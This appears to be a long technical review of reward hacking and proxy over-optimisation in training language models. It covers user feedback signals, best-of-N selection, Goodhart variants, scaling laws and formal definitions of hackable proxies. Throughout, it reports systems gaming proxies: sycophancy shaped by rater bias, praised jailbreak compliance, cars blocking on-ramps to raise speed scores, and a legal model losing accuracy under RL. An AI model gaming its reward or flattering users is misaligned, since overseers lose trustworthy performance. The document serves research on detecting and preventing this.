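A thumbs-down shows little about what went wrong, but users often explain the problem in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages.

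Praise was an unreliable guide to good replies. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts, and in LMSYS many of them were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, with users praising the model for complying. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether criticism could improve training. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite replies that users had criticised, showing it the criticism in some cases and only the original question in others. They trained two small models on the rewrites and had GPT-4 score the results on two benchmarks. Including the criticism raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which consists of short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder.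 In the most extreme case, it raised the MT-Bench score from 5.77 to 6.32 but lowered the WildBench score from 51.7 to 31.8.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that evaluations of this kind are at fault. They took 500 good replies and made four faulty versions of each, for instance by swapping cause and effect. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the 2,000 faulty replies, with or without feedback on the error. They did the same with 1,000 replies that real users had criticised.

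| Replies and model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real criticism, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real criticism, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A language model judge often missed these improvements. The researchers selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so that the right choice was clear. For real criticism, the judge chose that revision only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It tended to favour style changes over content corrections. If GPT-4 had the same weakness, Liu and colleagues may have underestimated the value of feedback.

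The results for inserted errors are more convincing than those for real criticism. The automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed well with human annotators on inserted errors (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only weakly on real criticism (0.24). For real criticism, the check also covers whether the revision did what the user wanted, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the user's request. The researchers used feedback only to revise individual replies, and they expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this.

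The two studies are compatible if feedback is mainly useful for its content. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the larger model only that something was wrong, it fixed 89.7% of the inserted errors, 3.4 percentage points more than with no feedback. With a full explanation, it fixed 95.6%. A thumbs-down carries about as much information as that warning, and it may be mistaken, whereas the feedback on inserted errors was accurate by design. Real users' criticism also often reflects personal taste. The researchers' filter classified only 47.9% of it as relevant to every user who might ask the same question. It excluded cases such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan.

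### Who votes, on what, and when

Very few users rate an assistant's replies. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 explicit dislikes and 10,337 cases of users repeating a question in 40,000 conversations with a large Chinese AI assistant. Repeated questions were about 160 times as common as dislikes, but they are a more ambiguous sign of trouble, since the user may just want a second version.

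A low response rate slows learning, and it also biases the data if voters or their conversations are atypical. Hearts on Meta AI, for example, cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues also labelled every reply without a heart as negative, so a correct answer to a tax question would usually count as a failure. With annotators, the company chooses which replies are rated, so it can select conversations that reflect its traffic, as Nie and colleagues did when they limited each character's share of the sample to 3%.

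Developers could try to predict the missing votes. Hong and colleagues asked 26 general-purpose language models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly to a reply, using a sample with equal numbers of each. The most accurate model was right 75.3% of the time but recognised only 61.5% of the bad reactions, and all 26 leaned towards predicting a good reaction. A model the researchers trained on about 17,000 real reactions recognised 72.4% of the bad ones. It can therefore replace missing votes better than a general-purpose model can, but it also learns the voters' biases.

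The person who votes has usually also written the prompt. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the prompt and judge the reply. Someone who asks for an opinion on their own business plan has a stake in the answer that an annotator lacks. Users also reveal things about themselves in conversation, and Williams and colleagues point out that a model can adapt its flattery to a particular user. It usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

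Users and annotators also judge different things. A user normally sees one reply and can't react to errors that aren't visible in it, such as a hidden booking error. Annotators often compare two replies to the same prompt. This difference in format may not matter much. When Han and colleagues split up pairs from a public dataset and trained a reward model on single replies labelled good or bad, its accuracy fell by only 3%. But every reply in that training data had a label, whereas real users choose which replies to label.

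Some evidence about what attracts votes comes from question sites rather than chatbots. *Too Good to Be Real* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with other answers to the same questions. Emotional appeal and memorable expression were associated with more votes, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with them. Chatbot users may respond differently, because readers of these sites may be looking for entertainment more than help.

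Annotators also disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies, then trained one reward model on unanimous judgements and another on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the two models were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, so the disagreement behaved largely like the random noise that averages out in the two-article example. Users tend to vote at the end of a conversation, and the effect of this habit does not average out, because it favours the same kinds of reply every time. Users rarely vote in the middle of a conversation, but a company can ask annotators to rate a clarifying question there. When rating advice, neither users nor annotators are likely to know how following it will turn out.

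## Why does optimising harder widen the gap?

The two-article page chooses only between a report and a quiz, which limits how much it can lose by following dwell time. A system that searches thousands of options can lose more because it tends to pick the ones its proxy overrates most, even when the proxy is right on average. Most research on the problem uses rewards instead of costs, so from here on higher values are better.

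### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest (best-of-N). Each reply has a true value V and a proxy score P = V + E, where E is the reward model's error. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The proxy scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation √2. According to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winning reply therefore has an average proxy score of √2 × 3.24, or about 4.6.

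V and E have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error. If the variances differ, the general rule is:

E[V | P] = P × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
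| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The gap grows with the number of candidates, but true value rises too. A developer who trusts the proxy scores will overestimate the replies by more and more, but will still get better replies by searching harder. The proxy's error does make the chosen reply worse than it could have been, since a perfect judge would have found one worth 3.2 among the same thousand candidates.

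Random errors on the news page averaged out because every visit brought a new one. Here the reward model gives the same reply the same score each time, so scoring the reply again repeats the error instead of averaging it out.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call selection on the proxy's error the "regressional" variant and point out that no inexact proxy can avoid it.

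### What makes true value fall

Searching more candidates starts to do harm only if the highest-scoring candidates are worse than those just below them. Rare, large errors can cause this. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy is exact, except that a bug replaces the score of one candidate in a thousand with a random number between 1 and 2. Across all candidates, the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.99. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average true value of 0.91, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 0.94. But the average falls to 0.68 with 1,000 candidates and to 0.50 with 10,000, which is no better than a random pick. A pool of 10,000 almost always contains candidates with bugged scores, and one of those gets picked because its score is above 1.

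A low average error is therefore weak protection against a widening gap. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a case where the loss from best-of-N is at least proportional to ε√N, up to a ceiling, where ε is the reward model's typical error. If ε is 0.01, the bound reaches its ceiling at N = 10,000.

Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are not very rare, have the same effect without any bug. Suppose again that true values lie between 0 and 1, and that a candidate scores 10. It could be an excellent candidate with an error of 9 or a worthless one with an error of 10. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the candidate is almost certainly excellent. If the likelihood of an error of size x falls as x^−3.5 (a power law), an error of 9 is only 1.4 times as likely, and this ratio approaches 1 as scores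 rise, so the most extreme scores are almost useless for judging quality. With exponential errors, the ratio is 2.7 at every high score, so the expected true value levels off as scores rise.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when the proxy's errors follow a power law, stricter selection first raises the true value of the selected candidates, then lowers it back to the average without selection. They suggest that when errors have thick tails, even a proxy with a 0.99 correlation with the true objective may do harm if it selects fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend the comparison to a wide range of error distributions.

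Developers often guard against such failures with a divergence budget, which limits how far the optimised policy may move from its starting policy. They usually measure this movement with KL divergence. For each output, KL divergence takes the logarithm of the optimised policy's probability divided by the starting policy's, and it averages the results over the optimised policy's outputs. Best-of-N has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm, so picking from 1,000 candidates gives a divergence of about 5.9.

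This limit fails when the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero divergence, with no gain in true value. For example, suppose the starting policy produces a certain worthless output once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at one million. A policy that produced it once in 10,000 times would raise the average proxy reward by about 100, at a divergence below 0.0005.

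Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They searched for token sequences that one of the models scores too highly. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise a chatbot's average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but both are small by current standards. The theorem showing that light-tailed errors are safe also requires the errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice.

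Errors can depend on true value if the reward model is less reliable on bad answers than on good ones. In Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada's *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), best-of-N is a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, and wrong answers have the lower average but the wider spread, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

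n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

Suppose right answers' proxy scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores average 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, this happens at about 7. As the number of candidates grows, the difference in spread comes to matter more than the difference in averages, so a test that compares answers two at a time can miss the problem.

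A reward model is also likely to be less reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may score a rambling answer above a concise one. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the "extremal" variant and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

Optimising a proxy can reduce true performance even while the policy remains close to the original. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%. The logged divergence was still only 0.007. On a larger set of 320 cases, the fully trained model's accuracy was 43 percentage points below the original model's, and its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations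 and legal jargon. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to risk for this reason. The risk depends on whether the optimiser can reach outputs that the proxy overrates more than others, since overrating every output by the same amount does no harm.

True value can also fall without any random error if the proxy omits part of the true objective. Suppose a newsroom has ten hours to divide between writing headlines (h) and checking facts (f). The true value of its work is √h + √f, but the proxy, clicks, depends only on √h.

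| Hours on headlines | Hours on facts | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

At first, optimising for clicks improves the newsroom's work, because it had neglected its headlines. After the midpoint, every further hour spent on clicks does more harm than good. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this result for a system that divides limited resources among several attributes. If the proxy ignores some of the attributes and optimisation converges, those attributes end up at their lowest possible level.

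A proxy can include every attribute and still measure one of them very inaccurately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have been shown, an effect the proxy underestimated. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy's correlation with the true score was 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best version's was 56,539.

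Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining variants arise when somebody acts on the proxy. In the "causal" variant, intervening to raise the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In the "adversarial" variant, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends, as the Facebook page owners did when they reposted whatever had already attracted clicks.

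### Measuring the rise and fall

These mechanisms would produce different curves, but plotting a real one takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the chatbot's replies.

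The gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then declined while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β). This formula was chosen using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

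The Gaussian example would produce the initial square-root rise, because the largest of N normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log N) and the divergence of best-of-N grows roughly as log N. But it cannot produce the decline. Gao and colleagues think α mainly reflects selection on random error, and β mainly reflects the proxy's failures on unfamiliar outputs. They did not test this interpretation separately, though larger proxies did have a smaller β for best-of-N, as one would expect if they were more robust.

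Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and more data helped after that. A larger chatbot started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a penalty for divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

A limit on divergence that suits one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, perhaps because some of its changes to the policy have little to do with the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

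### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. They prove that the average gain in true reward over the starting policy, Δ, satisfies

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

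Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses, K is the divergence budget, and M is the number of training comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. p is the share of possible responses that would suit a given prompt, so data from one prompt is more useful for others when p is higher. The model assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed.

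The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies:

- **Divergence.** The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, so it earns the average. A policy earns more only by shifting probability towards better responses, which uses up divergence. A standard inequality gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the best choice of t reduces the right-hand side to σ√(2K).
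- **Data.** M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The policy has no information about any others. At best it picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected gain from doing so is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose σ = 1 and p = 1%. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 4.2, and a divergence budget above 8.7 cannot raise this limit. With only 3,000 comparisons, the limit is 2.9, and a budget above 4.1 does not help. Removing 99% of the data therefore lowers the limit by less than a third. However, these limits are the best any method could achieve, and a real proxy trained on a small expert-labelled sample may gain less. Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from their first 2,000 comparisons.

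Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, K ~ log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The theorem supports the warning about small budgets better than the one about large budgets, because the proxy in their construction scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so optimising it harder is at worst useless. Over-optimisation does harm because real reward models have flaws, which the theorem does not cover.

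Their experiment resembles Gao and colleagues' but uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They fitted four functions of M to this peak. The R² values below are for the smallest proxy, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

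| Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| With noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

In the noisy version, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preferences. Across the noisy runs with the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter proxies, the predicted form had an R² between 0.947 and 0.963. It also held with an idealised form of reinforcement learning in place of best-of-N.

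The results are strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but they don't conclusively establish the formula. √log M is hard to distinguish from log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons because the relationship between them is almost linear over that range, though the predicted form fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The fits are also to the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the recommended budget. Because p is unknown in practice, a developer can get a growth rate from the rule but not a starting value.

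In both experiments, the gold model stands in for expert judgement, so the experiments measure how far a proxy drifts from another reward model and can't detect the gold model's own errors. If the proxy and the gold model both score confident prose too highly, a chatbot can exploit this without lowering its gold score. The gold model also labels the comparisons used to train the proxy, so more data bring the proxy closer to the objective the researchers judge it by. Thumbs-up votes would not do this for a company that trusts its experts more than its users, so for that company M is the number of expert comparisons alone.

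### Stopping near the peak

A developer using best-of-N can avoid over-optimisation by drawing fewer candidates, without retraining. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) provides a method, HedgeTune, for finding the right number. HedgeTune takes a sample of replies with both proxy scores and true rewards, and converts each proxy score to a percentile. It then estimates how average true reward changes with N, and finds the point where adding candidates stops helping.

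HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In one test, the researchers made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 replies. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft version achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

True reward can change direction more than once as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove that its curve can have as many turning points as the relationship between a reply's proxy rank and its true reward. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one, which would make the best N easy to find, but this needs a further condition. Suppose, for example, that the bug described earlier adds 10 to a candidate's score instead of replacing it. True value then falls from 0.94 at 100 candidates to 0.70 at 2,000, but recovers to 0.90 at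 10,000, because by then several candidates have the bug and the best of them is selected. A developer who sees the curve turn down should still stop increasing N unless there is evidence of a later recovery.

The labels are the main expense. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution, and with 1,000 candidates most come from the top 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 labelled replies would contain about one from that top 0.1%. Khalaf and colleagues could use thousands of replies per prompt because a gold model scored them. Human experts could not label that many.

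Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy scores, assume that the one with the higher average contains the right answers, and stop before the estimated n*. The rule depends on that assumption, which nobody can confirm from the scores alone. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness because it measured only users' reactions.

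It is uncertain how often developers need to stop early. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 replies per prompt and known correct answers. True performance rarely fell as N, the number of candidates drawn, increased, and it fell only in code generation. They used half of the data to check whether the top-scoring replies were worse than average and, if so, to set a cap on N. On the other half, this check predicted where a cap would help about as well as the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did. But a pool of 32 replies cannot show a decline that begins at 1,000, so a developer who plans to draw more than 32 candidates needs true labels from a larger pool.

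## How can the gap between proxy and truth be defined?

Average agreement between proxy and truth is a poor measure of the gap. The proxy with the bugged scores had a correlation of 0.99 with true value, but heavy selection still made it useless. Dwell time on the two-article page agrees with the editors much less often, yet a site that follows it does better than one that picks articles at random. A designer needs a definition that limits how much true performance a system can lose by optimising the proxy. Four definitions aim to do this, with different assumptions and guarantees.

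### How much true excess cost shows up in the proxy

Zhang and colleagues' definition uses costs, so lower values are better again here. Let π* be the policy in the class Π with the lowest true cost. The proxy is (α, Δ)-similar to the truth if every policy π in Π satisfies

proxy cost of π − proxy cost of π* ≥ α × (true cost of π − true cost of π*) − Δ

A policy that is worse than the best one must also score worse on the proxy, by at least α times the true difference, minus an allowance of Δ. A proxy is more useful when α is large and Δ is small.

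The policy with the lowest proxy cost cannot have a higher proxy cost than π*, so the left side is zero or negative for that policy. Its true regret is therefore at most Δ/α, however hard the system optimises. If the optimiser stops within η of the lowest proxy cost, the true regret is at most (Δ + η)/α.

The two-article page has four basic policies. The table compares each of them with π*, which always shows A.

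| Article on most visits / late evenings | True excess cost | Dwell excess cost | Δ needed if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A / B | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| B / A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B / B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

With α = 1, the smallest Δ that works for every policy is 0.12. A site that optimises dwell time perfectly therefore has a true regret of at most 0.12 per visit, and here that regret is 0.06. The limit is loose because it is derived only from the fact that the chosen policy's dwell cost is no higher than that of π*, when it is 0.06 lower. No other value of α gives a lower limit on this page.

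Zhang and colleagues work out α and Δ for several kinds of error. In two of their examples, the right label has a cost of 0 and any other label has a cost of 1. If each label is replaced by a uniformly random one with probability p, the proxy is (1 − p, 0)-similar to the truth. If the errors can fall anywhere and only their rate p is known, the proxy is (1, 2p)-similar, because the errors change any policy's cost by at most p and the difference between two policies by at most 2p. With p = 0.2, the guaranteed limit on regret is 0 for random errors and 0.4 for arbitrary ones.

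Dwell time also has an error rate of 0.2, but its errors are not random. The wrong article is only 0.3 worse than the right one, instead of 1, so Δ is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, as in the table.

In another example, the source identifies only the lowest-cost action, not the costs themselves. This source is (1, Δ)-similar to the full costs, where Δ is twice the probability that some other action's cost is no higher than that of π*'s choice. If π* chooses the single lowest-cost action in 95% of cases, Δ is 0.1.

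Ben-David and colleagues (2010), among other earlier theorists of learning from one source and performing on another, measured the gap differently. Zhang and colleagues summarise this measure as roughly the largest absolute difference between a policy's costs under the two sources. On the two-article page, that difference is 0.06 for all four policies. The proxy could make the chosen policy look 0.06 better than it is and the best policy look 0.06 worse, so the limit on regret is again 0.12.

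The two measures give different limits on regret in the version of the page where a random fifth of visits return swapped dwell costs. The largest difference is still 0.06, which gives the same limit of 0.12, although a site that follows this proxy has no regret. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the noisy proxy is (0.6, 0)-similar and the limit is zero, because the scaling factor α accounts for how the swaps shrink the differences between expected dwell costs.

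The older measure also increases with harmless errors. If dwell costs were 0.3 higher for both articles, the largest difference would rise to 0.36, but α and Δ would not change, because the extra cost cancels when two policies are compared. If the quiz's dwell cost on ordinary visits were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the proxy would exaggerate how bad the quiz is there. The largest difference would rise to 0.38, but Δ would stay at 0.12, because the one-sided inequality does not limit how bad an inferior policy may look.

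Every proxy satisfies the definition for some Δ, so the definition measures the gap but does not rule out any proxy. Δ also appears in Zhang and colleagues' regret bound for a learner with few expert labels, and more user feedback does not reduce Δ.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise. Ties do not count as opposite. Raising an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers the true reward.

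In their example, a robot's true reward is one point for each room it cleans: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, with one point each, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

The safe case no longer holds if the robot can randomise its choices. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point a day. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic with probability 0.9 earns an average of 0.9 proxy points and 1.9 true points a day. The proxy ignores the kitchen, so it ranks the first policy higher even though the second earns more true points.

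Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the policies include all randomised ones, an unhackable pair must either rank every policy identically or include a reward whose expected value is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards use genuinely different weights, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies close to optimal on the proxy are considered, since small changes are still possible among them. A finite list of policies always has at least one useful unhackable proxy, but learning algorithms usually adjust probabilities continuously.

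On the two-article page, the randomly swapped dwell costs pass this test because they rank all policies correctly. The biased dwell costs fail it.

Skalse and colleagues say the test is arguably too strict. A proxy can fail it because of a policy with high true reward and low proxy reward, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find that policy and then abandon it. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true rewards are nearly equal, or measuring how many pairs the proxy misorders.

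Suppose the proxy in the robot example instead gives 4 points for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 1 for the kitchen. This proxy is hackable, since it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together. But skipping any room loses at least as many proxy points as true points, so the proxy is (1, 0)-similar to the truth, and a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house. (α, Δ)-similarity compares each policy only with the best one, so it protects only the final result. Unhackability also ensures that no change of policy along the way raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

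### Correlation under a starting policy

Since almost no proxy is safe over all policies, designers can try to stay near a policy they already know. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define correlated proxies and reward hacking relative to such a base policy, for example a chatbot before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise when the base policy runs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

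One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars behave like human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After being optimised for average speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so this behaviour had almost no effect on the correlation between speed and commute time under human-like driving.

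Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on true reward that takes such shifts into account. It measures gains over the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) is a measure of divergence. For each choice the new policy makes, divide the new policy's probability by the base policy's, then average the results and subtract 1. The limit applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

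The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r² under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and calculated which would be worst for a given policy. This gives a limit that is never lower than the original:

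true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

The two-article page shows how both limits depend on the base policy. The table gives the results, in the page's own units, of switching the site from a base policy to the one that minimises dwell cost.

| Base policy | r | Actual true gain | Laidlaw and colleagues' limit | Liu and colleagues' limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either article at random | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
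| A on 90% of visits, at random | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.08 |

The same final policy counts as an improvement if the base policy is the random page, but as reward hacking if the base policy already shows A most of the time, because it is easier to fall below a better base policy.

A designer can avoid hacking by maximising the limit instead of the proxy. Keeping the base policy gives a limit of zero, so the maximum is never negative, but it may be zero. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the true reward and the proxy, yet no policy has a positive limit.

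The limit also explains why a correlation of 0.99 was not enough in the bug example. A policy that outputs only candidates with bugged scores has a proxy gain of about 3.4 standard deviations. The base policy outputs such a candidate one time in a thousand, so χ² is 999 and the term subtracted from the proxy gain is about 3.7. The limit is therefore negative, and the policy's true gain is in fact zero.

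Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on √χ² in five simulated environments, including a toy one. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in the four non-toy environments.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
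|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented hacking in every setting, although it recovered only a small part of the possible gain in the pandemic simulation. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer without access to that reward would have to choose the strength another way. The chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model, not from people.

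In tasks with many steps, it matters what the penalty measures. Penalising changes in individual insulin doses gave a true reward of −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy, because small reductions in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. The successful penalty compared how often the two policies reached each combination of situation and action. For a single decision, such as choosing an article, both kinds of penalty are the same. The usual penalty on KL divergence did almost as well for the chatbot, at 16.81.

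Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise their own limit and report higher worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across their environments. They also found that average reward was higher and less variable over a wide range of correlations. This is more informative than the worst-case result, because their method maximises worst-case reward.

### Wrong answers that group contexts correctly

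In the definitions so far, a proxy is useful to the extent that a system can safely follow it. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which a proxy helps even when its answers are wrong.

One example compares an experienced doctor with a student doctor. Two patients, both university students in their twenties, report headaches in the morning. The student doctor blames stress and suggests painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that headaches after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. The student doctor is wrong about what is causing the headaches but right that both patients have the same problem. If the student doctor always groups patients correctly, the experienced doctor needs to see only a few from each group to correct the advice for all of them.

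The conditions apply to the policies that would result from learning each source perfectly. The version on Zhu and colleagues' conference poster has three:

- For any two contexts, the difference between the expert's answers is at most a constant L times the difference between the proxy's answers. Contexts with identical proxy answers must therefore have identical expert answers, and similar proxy answers must not hide large differences between the expert's.
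- Every answer the expert gives in some context is one that the proxy gives in some context, though perhaps not the same one. The student must know about blood tests, even if they order them for the wrong patients.
- A small number of coordinates, D, is enough to describe all the proxy's answers.

An answer here is a probability distribution over possible responses. In an earlier preprint, contexts with the same expert answer also had to have the same proxy answer.

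Zhu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, adding one function to the proxy policy is enough to produce the expert's policy. The proxy policy consists of an encoder, which reduces a context to D coordinates, and a decoder, which turns the coordinates into an answer. The added function, called the adapter, sits between them and changes the coordinates to ones that the decoder turns into the right answer. The system first learns the encoder and decoder from plentiful proxy data, then freezes them and learns only the adapter from expert data.

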